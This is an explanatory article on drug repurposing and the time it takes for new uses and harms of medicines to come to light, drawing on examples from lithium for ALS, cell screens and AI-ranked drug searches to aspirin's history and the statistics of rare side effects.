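The evidence on substances other than alcohol is thin. Among the 13 smokers in Hendershot's trial, cigarette use fell faster with semaglutide, but Klausen and colleagues found no detectable effect among 31 smokers. *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (Kelley, 2026) reports that participants in Schacht's trial used cannabis on fewer days. For alcohol, Singh and Das note that no randomised trial has shown lasting abstinence or a benefit that continues after treatment stops. When drinking is the only reason to prescribe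 a GLP-1 drug, they advise doctors to do so only in specialist care or in trials.

### Lithium and ALS

Patients can also show that a drug does not work. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control movement and usually kills within a few years. In 2008 an Italian team reported that all 16 ALS patients who took lithium, an old psychiatric drug, were alive after 15 months, while nearly a third of an untreated group had died. Many patients did not want to wait for a larger trial and persuaded their doctors to prescribe lithium off-label.

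Some ALS patients taking lithium began to pool their results. Humberto Macedo, a patient in Brazil, and Karen Felzer, whose father had ALS, organised volunteers to record their doses and symptoms. Many did so on PatientsLikeMe, a website where members regularly scored their ability to speak, walk, swallow and breathe on a standard scale. Paul Wicks and colleagues at the company published an analysis in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2011. They matched 149 members who had taken lithium with 447 who had not and whose disease had progressed similarly before treatment began. After 12 months, lithium had made no difference.

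The matching was essential because ALS progresses at very different speeds in different patients. A patient who declines slowly on lithium may simply have a slow form of the disease, and cannot know how they would have done without the drug. Matching could not remove every difference between the groups, and everyone knew who was taking lithium. But hope would probably have made the drug look better than it was, so the negative result is fairly convincing, and randomised trials also found no benefit. The website's members could produce an answer quickly because many of them started lithium at about the same time and were already keeping comparable records.

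### What patients notice and what they miss

Patients, like doctors, are best at detecting effects that are quick, obvious and unlikely without the drug. A bald man who grows hair after taking a drug can be fairly sure the drug caused it, even without a control group, because baldness rarely reverses by itself. Reduced drinking is harder to attribute to a drug, because people often cut down for other reasons. They can tell that they want alcohol less, but they can't tell from their own experience how much of the change the drug caused.

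Slow effects are harder to notice, especially when they resemble the ordinary course of a disease. When amantadine stops helping someone with Parkinson's disease, the patient may reasonably think the disease has got worse. If a drug slowed the disease by a tenth, nobody taking it could tell.

Patients also miss a drug's rare effects and the events it prevents. If a drug prevents a heart attack, the patient never finds out, and a patient who has a heart attack because of a drug will probably blame age, diet or bad luck. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects, but the pregnant women who took it only felt calmer and less sick. The damage became visible months later, in their children, and doctors had to compare many births before they could identify the cause.

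## Systematic searches for new uses of approved drugs

A doctor or patient can notice a new use only if someone with the right illness happens to take the drug. Most combinations of drug and disease rarely or never occur in practice. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) covers 7,957 approved and experimental drugs and 17,080 diseases, which make about 136 million possible pairs. To check more of these pairs, researchers test whole collections of drugs in the laboratory or search databases for promising matches.

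### Screening drugs on cells

A laboratory screen needs a drug library (a physical collection of compounds) and living cells that stand in for the disease. The US National Institutes of Health keeps a library of about 3,000 approved drugs, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Drug Repurposing* (2026), the non-profit's record of a public meeting it held for the FDA in August. Researchers typically grow the cells in plates with 96 or 384 small wells and add a different drug to each well. After a few days they measure something simple, such as how many cells are still alive or how much virus they contain. A drug is a hit if the result differs from that of untreated cells by more than a set amount. They then retest the hits at several doses, because many substances kill cancer cells at concentrations that would also kill the patient.

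In *Discovering the anti-cancer potential of non-oncology drugs by systematic viability profiling*, Corsello, Nagari and colleagues (2020) describe a screen at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts that tested 4,518 drugs, 3,466 of them unrelated to cancer, on 578 human cancer cell lines from 24 types of tumour. Each cell line carried its own DNA barcode, so the team could grow 25 lines together and then work out how many cells of each had survived. They first tested every drug at a single dose for five days, then retested 1,448 of them at eight doses. Just over half of the retested drugs were for conditions other than cancer.

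A useful cancer drug has to kill some cells and spare others, ideally because of a feature that doctors can test for in a patient's tumour. Corsello and colleagues therefore looked for drugs that split the cell lines into sensitive and resistant groups, and whose effect a computer model could predict from the cells' genes and other molecular features. Only 49 of the non-cancer drugs, about 1.4 percent, met both criteria. One was tepoxalin, an anti-inflammatory for dogs with arthritis. It killed cells with high levels of a protein known to make tumours resistant to chemotherapy. None of more than 100 similar anti-inflammatories had this effect.

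Most doctors in the survey of the 1998 drugs said they had reasoned from a drug's known pharmacology. Such reasoning would probably have missed most of the Broad Institute's findings. Fewer than one in 100 of the active non-cancer drugs killed cells in a pattern that resembled the effect of disabling the drug's known target, so most of the active drugs seem to have killed cells in some way nobody knew about. A screen can find such effects because nobody needs a reason to try each drug.

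A drug that works on cells in the laboratory may not work in patients. Corsello and colleagues expected that most of their findings would not be suitable for immediate testing in people. One of the drugs they followed up was disulfiram, which is used to treat alcohol dependence. *Overcoming cancer therapeutic bottleneck by drug repurposing* describes an earlier screen that had also identified it. In a randomised trial published in 2023, adding disulfiram and copper to chemotherapy did not help patients with recurrent glioblastoma, a brain cancer, live longer. The trial did not select patients by the genetic marker that Corsello and colleagues had found, so disulfiram might still work for a different group of patients.

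Many hits fail because few drugs in a library would help with any given disease, so even a low error rate can produce more false hits than true ones. If three drugs in a library of 3,000 would help, and a screen catches all three but wrongly flags 2 percent of the others, about 60 of its 63 hits will be false. Even a real effect may not apply to other patients. Matthew Hall, whose laboratories run the NIH screens, told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting about three drugs that looked promising in cells from patients with Sanfilippo syndrome, a rare inherited disease. One patient was apparently benefiting from one of the drugs, but it did not work on cells from other people with the syndrome.

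Occasionally a screen leads directly to a patient's treatment. Brain infection with the amoeba *Balamuthia mandrillaris* kills more than 95 percent of patients. According to slides from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, researchers in San Francisco reported in 2018 that they had tested 2,177 drugs against the amoeba. Nitroxoline, which European doctors had used against urinary infections for about 50 years, killed it. A few years later, a doctor in the same city found the paper while her patient was dying. She obtained the drug from abroad with emergency permission, and he recovered.

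The mother of a dying girl then wrote to everyone whom that doctor had thanked in her published report. Heather Stone, an FDA analyst, replied and helped get the drug to the girl, who also recovered. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now recommends nitroxoline for these infections. Stone thinks about half of patients respond, but this is a rough estimate from very few cases, and doctors may be more likely to report survivors. Even so, two recoveries are striking because the infection kills nearly everyone who gets it.

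### Matching gene-expression signatures

Another method compares how diseases and drugs affect gene activity. Researchers measure which genes are unusually active or inactive in diseased tissue, a pattern called the disease's signature. They also treat cells with many drugs and record how each one changes gene activity. The best-known collection of these records is the Connectivity Map, which the Broad Institute launched in 2006 with 164 compounds and had expanded to more than a million profiles by 2017.

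A user enters a disease signature, and the software looks for drugs with the opposite effect. For each drug, the original version ordered all the genes from the one whose activity the drug raised most to the one it lowered most. It then checked whether the genes overactive in the disease clustered near the bottom of the list and the underactive ones near the top. The software ranks all the drugs, and a hit is one that opposes the signature much more strongly than chance would explain.

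In 2011 a team at Stanford used this approach to propose topiramate, an epilepsy drug, for inflammatory bowel disease. It reduced bowel damage in rats. But a few years later, other researchers checked American insurance records and found that patients with the disease who took topiramate had no fewer flare-ups than patients on comparable drugs. A signature may reflect the consequences of a disease rather than its causes, in which case reversing it may not help patients. The drug's profile also comes from cells in a dish, which may respond differently from a patient's bowel.

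### Emulating trials with health records

Researchers can use health records to find new uses for drugs, as well as to check the results of other methods. In trial emulation, they write the protocol for the randomised trial they would like to run, specifying who would be eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what outcome to count. They then imitate the trial with records of ordinary care. They pick out patients who met the criteria and had just started either the drug of interest or an alternative, and adjust for differences between the groups, such as age and other illnesses. This gives an estimate of how much the drug changed the outcome. A hit is a benefit that is too large to be chance and persists when the researchers vary their assumptions.

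Studies of health records can mislead if they start following patients at the wrong time. Several had suggested that statins, which lower cholesterol, greatly reduce the risk of cancer. Some of these counted people as long-term users because of prescriptions they received after follow-up began. This made statins look more protective, because people had to stay alive, and usually fairly well, for years to be counted as long-term users. In 2019 researchers at Harvard emulated a trial using the records of more than 700,000 British adults, following each patient from the time they became eligible and either did or did not start a statin. They found that statins had little or no effect on cancer over ten years, which agreed with the randomised trials.

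The advantage of emulation is that it measures what happened to patients rather than to cells. But it works only for drugs that many people with the relevant disease already take, so it could not have found nitroxoline. Researchers also can't adjust for anything the records leave out, such as a doctor's impression that one patient was frailer than another.

### Ranking drug and disease pairs

Computer models can evaluate pairs of drugs and diseases that no doctor has tried. Huang and colleagues' model, TxGNN, starts from a knowledge graph, a network of medical facts. The graph has 123,527 points, which represent things such as drugs, diseases, genes and symptoms, and about eight million links that record how they are related. The links include 9,388 approved or accepted treatments and 30,675 contraindications, cases in which a patient should not take a drug.

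The model turns each point into a list of numbers that summarises its connections. For a disease about which little is known, it borrows information from diseases with similar connections. It then calculates how likely a drug is to treat the disease:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_k h_{i,k}\, w_{r,k}\, h_{j,k}\right)}$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of numbers for the disease, $h_j$ is the list for the drug, and $w_r$ holds the weights the model learned for the relation $r$, either treatment or contraindication. The score is between 0 and 1. TxGNN ranks the drugs by this score and people decide how far down to look, so a hit is a drug near the top.

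To test TxGNN, Huang and colleagues hid all the known treatments for a group of related diseases and measured how well the model recovered them. It beat eight other methods in each of nine disease areas, though by only 0.5 percent in one. They also compared its suggestions with the records of 1.27 million patients at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and found that doctors there prescribed the model's top suggestion for a disease more often than expected by chance. This is encouraging, but doctors often prescribe off-label on weak evidence, and the result doesn't show that the patients got better.

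A harder test used ten treatments that the FDA approved after the model's data ended. TxGNN placed two of them in the top 5 percent of its rankings. Random rankings would do at least that well about 9 percent of the time, so the result is weak support at best. Some of the examples are also less persuasive than they look. For Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, the model ranked deferasirox first, but the evidence Huang and colleagues cite is that the drug removes iron from the liver.

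Every Cure, an American non-profit organisation, scores every drug against every disease in a similar way. It combines more than a dozen computational methods, and its medical staff review the highest-scoring pairs. Its co-founder, David Fajgenbaum, is a doctor with Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder. He told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting that he had been well for more than twelve years on sirolimus, a drug made for a different condition, which he had first tried on himself.

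### Covid-19 as a test of the searches

In early 2020, researchers worldwide began looking for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. Large randomised trials followed within months, so we can check whether the proposed drugs worked.

*Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2* (Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues, 2021) counts 1,974 drugs and experimental compounds that researchers had reported to be active against SARS-CoV-2 in the laboratory. Most of these drugs act on human proteins, so it was odd that so many stopped a virus. Many were greasy, positively charged molecules. Such molecules collect inside cells and can cause phospholipidosis, a build-up of fatty substances that disturbs the membranes the virus needs to multiply.

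Tummino and colleagues tested 16 drugs that cause phospholipidosis and found that the more of it a drug caused, the less virus the cells contained. They then looked at 310 hits from 12 published screens. About 60 percent had the suspect chemical properties, and 34 percent also closely resembled drugs known to cause the build-up. Finally, they gave four of the most potent drugs to infected mice. The drugs reached high concentrations in the animals' lungs but had little effect on the virus, while remdesivir, an antiviral that works in a different way, reduced it at least a hundredfold.

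Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023) dispute this explanation in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*. They report that chloroquine, a malaria drug, fails to stop the virus in another line of lung cells, while the antidepressant fluoxetine stops it both there and in slices of human lung. They argue that the results depend on the type of cell. If they are right, phospholipidosis explains fewer of the false hits, but a screen on a single type of cell is no more trustworthy. Researchers can now check drugs for phospholipidosis. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs* describes tests of more than 5,000 drugs and a model that predicts which others will cause it.

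Hydroxychloroquine, a close relative of chloroquine, became the best-known false lead. RECOVERY, a British trial that compared several treatments with usual hospital care, reported in June 2020 that the drug did not save lives. Some 27 percent of patients who received it died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those who received usual care.

The same trial, RECOVERY, established dexamethasone, a cheap steroid about 60 years old, as a treatment for severe COVID-19. Doctors had long disagreed about whether steroids help in severe lung infections, so the idea of testing one did not require a computer search. The trial compared 2,104 patients given dexamethasone with 4,321 given usual care. Within 28 days, 22.9 percent of the dexamethasone group had died, compared with 25.7 percent of the usual care group. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 percent. Patients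 who did not need oxygen did not benefit and may have done worse. Doctors would hardly have noticed such a small overall difference in their own patients. A search for antivirals in cells would also have missed the drug, because it works by dampening the patient's immune response.

Baricitinib is the main success of computer searches. *The AI-Assisted Identification and Clinical Efficacy of Baricitinib* describes how scientists at BenevolentAI, a London company, searched a knowledge graph in January 2020 for approved drugs that might treat COVID-19. The graph contained relationships that software had extracted from the scientific literature, and the scientists explored them using interactive tools and their own judgement. They chose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, because it reduces inflammation and because they expected it to block proteins that help the virus enter cells. They published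 the proposal in early February.

The first large trial, published that December, compared baricitinib plus remdesivir with remdesivir alone. *The 15-Months Clinical Experience of SARS-CoV-2* reports that patients who needed high-flow oxygen or a breathing mask recovered in 10 days on the combination, compared with 18 days on remdesivir alone. According to *Oral antiviral treatments for COVID-19*, later trials found that baricitinib lowered mortality even in patients already receiving standard care that included dexamethasone. The RECOVERY trial confirmed this in March 2022 with more than 8,000 patients. Of those given baricitinib, 12 percent died, compared with 14 percent of those who did not receive it.

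| Drug | Source of the idea | Date of the idea | Result in large trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | Tests of related chloroquine on infected cells | February 2020 | No benefit, June 2020 |
| Dexamethasone | Doctors' use of steroids in other lung diseases | Before the pandemic; trial began March 2020 | Fewer deaths, June 2020 |
| Baricitinib | AI-aided search | January to February 2020 | Faster recovery, December 2020; fewer deaths confirmed, March 2022 |

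The AI-aided search took weeks, but the first trial appeared ten months later, and RECOVERY confirmed the effect on deaths more than two years after the search. It is hard to say how much the software contributed. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* calls baricitinib one of the clearest examples of the method and notes that laboratory experiments confirmed its action on the proteins involved in viral entry. But the drug's effect on inflammation was already known, and the success of dexamethasone suggests that this effect was probably more important. Doctors might well have tried baricitinib without the software. One success is also weak evidence of how often such searches are right, because measuring that would require a list of every drug they proposed.

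### Searches in 2026

On 12 May 2026 the FDA published *Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information*, which asked the public to suggest new uses for approved drugs. It focused on drugs that no company seems interested in getting approved for another use. The FDA invited three kinds of suggestion: uses that may already have enough evidence for approval, uses with early signs of benefit in patients, and uses supported by laboratory screens or AI but no clinical evidence. The request did not change the standard for approval, which normally requires well-controlled studies showing that the drug works.

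By July the FDA had received 608 comments, or 547 after it removed near-duplicates. An early analysis, presented at the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting, found 132 distinct drug-disease pairs. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that some clinics offer for depression, appeared in about 40 percent of the comments, partly because a company had urged patients and clinicians to write in. Caroline Huang of the FDA said the number of comments would not affect whether a use had enough evidence.

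Published research sometimes provides enough evidence to approve a drug for a new use. The FDA recently approved leucovorin, a form of folate, for a rare genetic disorder that keeps folate from reaching the brain. The agency relied on a systematic review of published research, including reports of individual patients, and on an understanding of how the drug works. Reviewing published research is much cheaper than running a new trial, but it is unlikely to provide enough evidence for a common disease in which patients vary widely and often improve on their own.

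About one in 1,000 of the ideas Every Cure has reviewed has become an active programme. Fajgenbaum told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting that his organisation had reviewed almost 15,000 ideas in a year and a half, nearly all from its AI system. Several hundred went on to a review lasting a couple of days, and a smaller number to one lasting months. Fourteen are now active programmes, of which three are in laboratory studies and a handful are in clinical research or close to starting a trial. These are Every Cure's own numbers, and it may have dropped some ideas for lack of staff or money rather than because they were wrong.

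Every Cure's most advanced example is lenalidomide, a relative of thalidomide that doctors use against myeloma. In July 2026 the organisation began to publicise the drug for Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells accumulate in the lymph nodes and elsewhere. An influential American cancer guideline now lists lenalidomide with dexamethasone as a preferred first treatment. The listing will probably get the drug to more patients, but it doesn't show that the drug has succeeded in a trial.

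Other recent results are at an earlier stage. An NIH search tool suggested guanfacine, a blood-pressure drug, for SHINE syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's slides show a child's colouring before and after five months of treatment. The colouring clearly improved, but children also get better at colouring as they grow. In September pharmaphorum's *AI spots drugs that may be repurposed for priority pathogen* (2026) reported that an AI search through thousands of drug molecules had found some with activity against *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia. Nearly seven years after BenevolentAI's search, the evidence for baricitinib is still much stronger than for any of these.

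Screens and models have made candidates easy to find, and the bottleneck is now confirming them. Every Cure can review between 500 and 1,000 ideas a month, while RECOVERY needed more than 6,000 patients to answer one question about dexamethasone. Janet Woodcock, a former acting head of the FDA who sits on Every Cure's board, told the Reagan-Udall Foundation meeting that identifying candidates is "the fun part". She was much less sure who would produce the evidence for an old drug, who at the FDA would review it, and how the result would reach doctors, since hardly any of them read a generic's label.

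## How long new drug uses and harms take to come to light

Scientists proposed baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19 within weeks of the outbreak, but it took two years to confirm that it saved lives. Most of the delay with propranolol came before anyone noticed its effect on haemangiomas, which took nearly half a century. Faster trials would have confirmed baricitinib's benefit sooner, but they wouldn't have helped with propranolol because nobody had thought to test it on haemangiomas.

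The discovery lag, the time from a product's release to the recognition of a use or harm, is easier to understand as four stages. Someone has to observe the effect, and someone has to report it where others can find it. Researchers then have to confirm it. Finally, regulators, companies and doctors have to respond, for example by approving the use, adding a warning or changing what they prescribe.

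### Aspirin and heart attacks

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people took it for pain and fever. The drug also makes platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, less sticky, so it can prevent some of the clots that cause heart attacks. Lawrence Craven, a family doctor in Glendale, California, came across this effect through a harmful side effect. Desborough and Keeling recount in *The aspirin story* that he gave patients chewing gum containing aspirin to relieve pain after tonsil operations. Many chewed far more than he had prescribed, and often bled seriously. Craven reasoned that a drug that made people bleed might also prevent dangerous clots.

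Craven began recommending daily aspirin to his patients. None of the first 400 had a heart attack between 1948 and 1950, according to *Dental Extraction Can Be Performed Safely in Patients on Aspirin Therapy*. He described his experience in American medical journals in 1950, 1953 and 1956. In the 1956 report, which Peter Elwood quotes in the James Lind Library's *The first randomized trial of aspirin for heart attack*, Craven said that about 8,000 people were taking aspirin and that he still knew of no heart attack among those who had kept to the regime.

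Craven's evidence was poor because he had no comparison group and his results were implausibly good. Suppose that one in 200 of his 8,000 people, or 40, would normally have had a heart attack each year. If aspirin prevented a quarter of these, roughly its effect in later trials, there would still have been 30 a year, but Craven reported none. He may not have heard about some heart attacks, or may have decided that the people who had them had not taken their aspirin faithfully.

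Craven took aspirin every day himself and died of a heart attack in 1957. A doctor who knew him told the Los Angeles Times, in *Return of the Wonder Drug* (1988), that Craven's death had made people sceptical. One death is weak evidence against a drug that prevents only some heart attacks, but doctors largely forgot his reports for the next decade.

Interest revived once researchers had a better idea of how aspirin might work. In 1967 two American doctors, Harvey Weiss and Louis Aledort, reported that aspirin inhibited platelets in healthy volunteers, and blood specialists in Britain and the United States called for a trial. Elwood and his colleague Archie Cochrane started one in Wales in 1970. They gave men who had recently had a heart attack either one aspirin a day or a placebo.

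Early in 1972 Hershel Jick, a pharmacologist in Boston, telephoned Elwood's team. Jick's group was interviewing hospital patients to look for unsuspected harms of drugs, and had found that people who survived heart attacks were less likely than other patients to have been taking aspirin. Either aspirin was preventing heart attacks, or it was killing people before the group could interview them. Elwood's team reluctantly looked early at the results of its own aspirin trial. Six men on aspirin had died, compared with eleven on placebo, which reassured the researchers enough to expand the trial.

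By the end of the trial, 47 men had died on aspirin and 61 on placebo. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Acetyl Salicyclic Acid in the Secondary Prevention* (Elwood, Cochrane and colleagues, 1974) described the results as statistically inconclusive. The trial was too small, with 1,239 men. If 10 percent of untreated men die and aspirin prevents 23 percent of those deaths, a trial needs about 4,800 patients for a four-in-five chance of a statistically significant result.

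Researchers had completed six trials by 1980. Each found fewer deaths with aspirin, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Elwood and Cochrane then combined the six trials, which had 10,859 patients in total, and calculated that aspirin reduced deaths by 23 percent. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times. Richard Peto, a statistician at Oxford, presented a more sophisticated analysis the same year.

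The FDA accepted in 1985 that aspirin can reduce some patients' risk of a heart attack, according to *Aspirin and myocardial infarction*. Most doctors waited for ISIS-2, a trial of 17,187 patients who had just had symptoms of a heart attack. Its results, published in 1988, showed that aspirin reduced deaths over five weeks by about a fifth. Smith, Elwood and colleagues (2014), in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference*, describe an expert who had refused to enter his patients in the trial because he was certain aspirin would not work, but who changed his practice as soon as he saw the results.

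| Stage | Dates for aspirin and heart attacks | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Release to observation | 1899 to 1948 | 49 years |
| Observation to report | 1948 to 1950 | 2 years |
| Report to confirmation | 1950 to 1980 | 30 years |
| Confirmation to response | 1980 to 1985 (FDA) or 1988 (wide use) | 5 to 8 years |

The dates depend partly on judgement, since someone who found the combined trials unconvincing would put confirmation in 1988. However the dates are set, observation and confirmation took most of the time. Both were slow largely because nobody can see a heart attack that a drug has prevented.

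The trials also confirmed only part of what Craven believed. *Preventing premature cardiovascular mortality* explains that aspirin remains a standard treatment after a heart attack, but that guidelines no longer recommend it routinely for people without heart disease. The risk of bleeding often outweighs the benefit, especially in older adults. Many of the people Craven advised probably did not have heart disease.

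### What a trial of 1,000 people can miss

The chance of observing a rare effect before a drug goes on sale depends on the size of the trials. If an effect occurs in a fraction p of patients, and a trial gives the drug to n people, the chance of seeing at least one case is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one case. Even if a case did occur, the investigators might well attribute it to coincidence.

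Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, counted the people who had received each of 498 new medicines before the European Union approved them between 2011 and 2023. About half of the medicines had been given to fewer than 1,000 people. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for those for rare diseases. The overall median fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017, largely because more of the new medicines were for rare diseases or narrow groups of patients.

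The length of treatment matters as well as the number of people. Picato, a gel for sun-damaged skin, reached the European market in 2012. According to the public assessment that Bouwman and colleagues consulted, it had been tested on 1,165 people, none of whom had used it for more than three days. Evidence later linked it to skin cancer, and its maker withdrew it in 2020. A trial ten times as large would still have missed the cancers if follow-up had ended just as early.

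When a trial finds no cases at all, researchers can use the rule of three to estimate how common the effect might still be. They look for the largest p that would leave at least a 5 percent chance of seeing no cases:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 1,000 people with no cases of liver failure is therefore compatible with a risk of up to 3 in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, as many as 3,000 could suffer liver failure, though the true risk may be zero. The approximation works for samples of more than about 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which adds that researchers should also ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harms. A trial that never tested anyone's liver could report no cases of mild liver damage however common it was.

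The rule also applies to subgroups, where the upper limit is often much higher. If only 50 of the 1,000 participants were over 75, the upper limit for that age group is 3 in 50, or 6 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators want companies to use the rule for harms that first come to light after approval, because the number of reports is a poor guide to how often a harm occurs. The resulting figure can be far above the true rate. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000, and was absent from a trial of 1,000, could appear on the label with a frequency of up to one in 333.

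### The expected wait for a first report

After release, many more people take the drug, and the chance of a case rises quickly. But a case adds to what anyone knows only if someone connects it with the drug and reports it. If use is steady and cases are independent of one another, the expected wait for the first report is

$$T = \frac{1}{u \times p \times d \times r}$$

where u is the number of uses per month (here, courses of treatment), p is the chance that a use produces the effect, d is the chance that someone notices it and suspects the drug, and r is the chance that they report it.

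Suppose doctors start 20,000 patients a month on a drug that damages the liver of one in 10,000. That makes two cases a month. If doctors suspect the drug in a quarter of cases and report a tenth of those, there will be an average of 0.05 reports a month, and the expected wait for the first report is 20 months. For a drug with 1,000 new patients a month, the expected wait would be 400 months, or more than 33 years.

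These are averages, and actual times vary widely by chance. There is about a 37 percent chance that nobody will have reported a case after 20 months, and about a 5 percent chance after 60 months. One report is seldom enough to persuade anyone, and the third would take 60 months on average, unless news of the first made doctors more alert.

In this example 40 patients suffer liver damage, on average, by the time of the first report. Doubling the drug's sales would halve the wait to ten months, but the number of patients would still be 40, because cases would occur twice as fast. Under these assumptions the expected number depends only on the chances of noticing and reporting:

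$$u \times p \times T = \frac{1}{d \times r}$$

Wide use therefore brings a harm to light sooner but doesn't reduce the number of people hurt before it is discovered. Better noticing or reporting reduces both the delay and the number hurt. The time an effect takes to develop has to be added to the formula's result. A cancer that appears five years after treatment can't be reported in the second month, however many people take the drug.

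Some kinds of effects are much more likely than others to be noticed and reported. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* examined weight-loss drugs that act on the brain. The median time from launch to the first published report was 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse. People with failing hearts go to a doctor, while people who abuse a drug have reason to hide it. The drugs' ages may also explain part of the difference, since the time from launch to first report has shortened over the decades.

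### From the first report to withdrawal

The most detailed measurements of the later stages come from drugs withdrawn for causing harm. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched the world literature for when each drug was launched, when the harm was first reported and when the drug was first withdrawn in any country.

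| Interval | Median, all 462 drugs | Median, drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first two medians do not add up to the third because a different drug can fall in the middle for each interval.

Harms seem to come to light much sooner for newer drugs, at least partly because the search covered withdrawals only up to 2014. A drug launched in 2004 could be included only if its harm came to light and some country withdrew it within ten years, while a drug launched in 1954 had 60 years. The figures therefore leave out recent drugs whose harms take longer to discover. Reporting has probably become faster as well, but these figures can't show by how much.

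The response to reports does not seem to have improved in the same way. Among drugs launched after 1960, Onakpoya and colleagues found that the interval between first report and withdrawal had not consistently shortened, even though the missing slow cases should have made recent responses look quicker. Drugs whose harms were reported sooner did not leave the market any sooner after the report.

Delays were common even when patients had died. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) identified 95 drugs that companies or regulators had withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 percent were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, but 47 percent were not withdrawn anywhere for more than two years. The first death linked to the painkiller metamizole was reported in 1952, and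 the first withdrawals, in Norway and Sweden, came in 1974.

Some delay is reasonable, because sick people die while taking harmless drugs, and withdrawing a useful drug by mistake also hurts patients. But regulators often acted without waiting for formal confirmation. For 71 percent of the 462 withdrawn drugs, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports or similar evidence. Craven also had case reports, but doctors waited three decades for trials. A regulator who suspects a serious harm may sensibly act on weaker evidence than a doctor needs before giving a new treatment to healthy people.

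### New indications and the arrival of generics

For beneficial uses, the easiest date to find is usually when a regulator approved the new indication. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues followed 197 drugs, of which 64 (32 percent) gained a total of 116 new indications after approval. A drug's chance of gaining one peaked at just over 4 percent a year, one to two years after its approval, and had fallen below 1 percent by 15 years. Only three of the 116 came after generics had arrived.

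Patents explain much of this pattern. While a patent keeps competitors out, the company that pays for a trial of a new use also collects the extra sales. Once generics are available, doctors can prescribe the cheaper copies for the new use, and the company may never recover the cost of the trial. To encourage such trials, American law gives a company exclusive rights to a new use for three years, or seven if the disease is rare. These rights are hard to enforce because a generic maker can sell its copy for the old use and doctors can prescribe it off-label for the new one. About three quarters of these exclusive periods ended before generics arrived, when the company usually had other protection.

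Drugs also gain fewer indications as they age because the obvious uses run out. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues tried to separate the effect of age from that of generic competition by comparing drugs of the same age that were nearer to or further from facing generics. They estimated that without the effect of approaching or existing generics, the drugs would have gained 134 indications instead of 116, an increase of 16 percent. This estimate is probably too low, because companies know that generics will come eventually, and that may discourage them from running a trial even when generics are ten years away.

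Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Timing and Characteristics of Supplemental Indications for Medicines* that late indications are fairly common. They examined 97 small-molecule drugs (chemically simple enough to make as ordinary pills) that the FDA first approved between 2004 and 2015. These drugs gained 183 later indications, of which 44 (24.0 percent) came at least nine years after the first approval. For biologics, which are larger molecules made in living cells, 7 of 70 later indications came after 13 years or more.

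The drug company Eli Lilly paid for the study and employed two of its authors. It has an interest in the result, because late indications strengthen the argument that a 2022 American law will discourage useful research. The law allows lower negotiated prices to take effect nine years after approval for small molecules and 13 years for biologics. Still, the count is simple, and it may be too low because the researchers read the labels in 2024, when the drugs approved in 2015 had barely reached nine years.

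The two studies are compatible. Generics typically arrive 12 to 14 years after a drug's approval, so a company can add an indication in year nine or ten and still have some time to profit from it. However, both studies measure when indications were approved, not when they were discovered. A trial good enough for the FDA usually takes years, so if an indication is approved a year after launch, the company almost certainly had the idea before launch. Many of the early indications were therefore discovered before release.

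Late approvals can also make discovery look slower than it was, because an approval date mostly reflects when a company thought a use was worth the cost of proving. Zhu and colleagues did not count off-label use before approval, so specialists may have known since year two about a use approved in year ten. Europe approved propranolol for haemangiomas six years after the Bordeaux doctors published their letter, and the FDA accepted aspirin's benefit 35 years after Craven's first report. Some uses, such as trazodone for insomnia, never reach the label.

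### Safety warnings after approval

Companies have less control over the dates of safety warnings, since regulators can insist on them. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017) reports in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32 percent had a safety event during a median follow-up of 11.7 years. The 123 events were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and 59 FDA public safety announcements. The first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval, according to Fricker on the medical news site ecancer.

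The 4.2 years include all four stages. By the time the FDA adds a boxed warning, someone has noticed the harm and reported it, and the agency has usually spent some time investigating it. Doctors who read the early case reports could have known about some of these harms well before the warning.

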